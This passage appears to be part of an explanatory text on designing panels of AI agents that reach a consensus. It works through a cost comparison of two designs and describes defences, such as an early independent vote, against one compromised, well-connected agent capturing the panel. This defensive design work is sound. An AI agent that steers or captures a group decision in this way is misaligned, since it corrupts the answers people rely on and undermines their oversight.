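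Each run ends in a right consensus, a wrong consensus or no consensus among the ordinary agents, and the designer should record all three separately. Suppose that, in 100 runs with one fixed agent, design A produces 88 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 2 deadlocks, while design B produces 70, 1 and 29. Design A is right more often, but B is the better choice if deadlocked questions go to a person and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a deadlock. Counting each deadlock as 1 and each wrong answer as 10, A's failures total 102 and B's total 39.

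If one well-connected agent can capture the panel, the designer can reduce its share of the messages or take a vote before any agent reads another's answer. In that vote, a compromised agent has one vote in nine, regardless of its position in the network.
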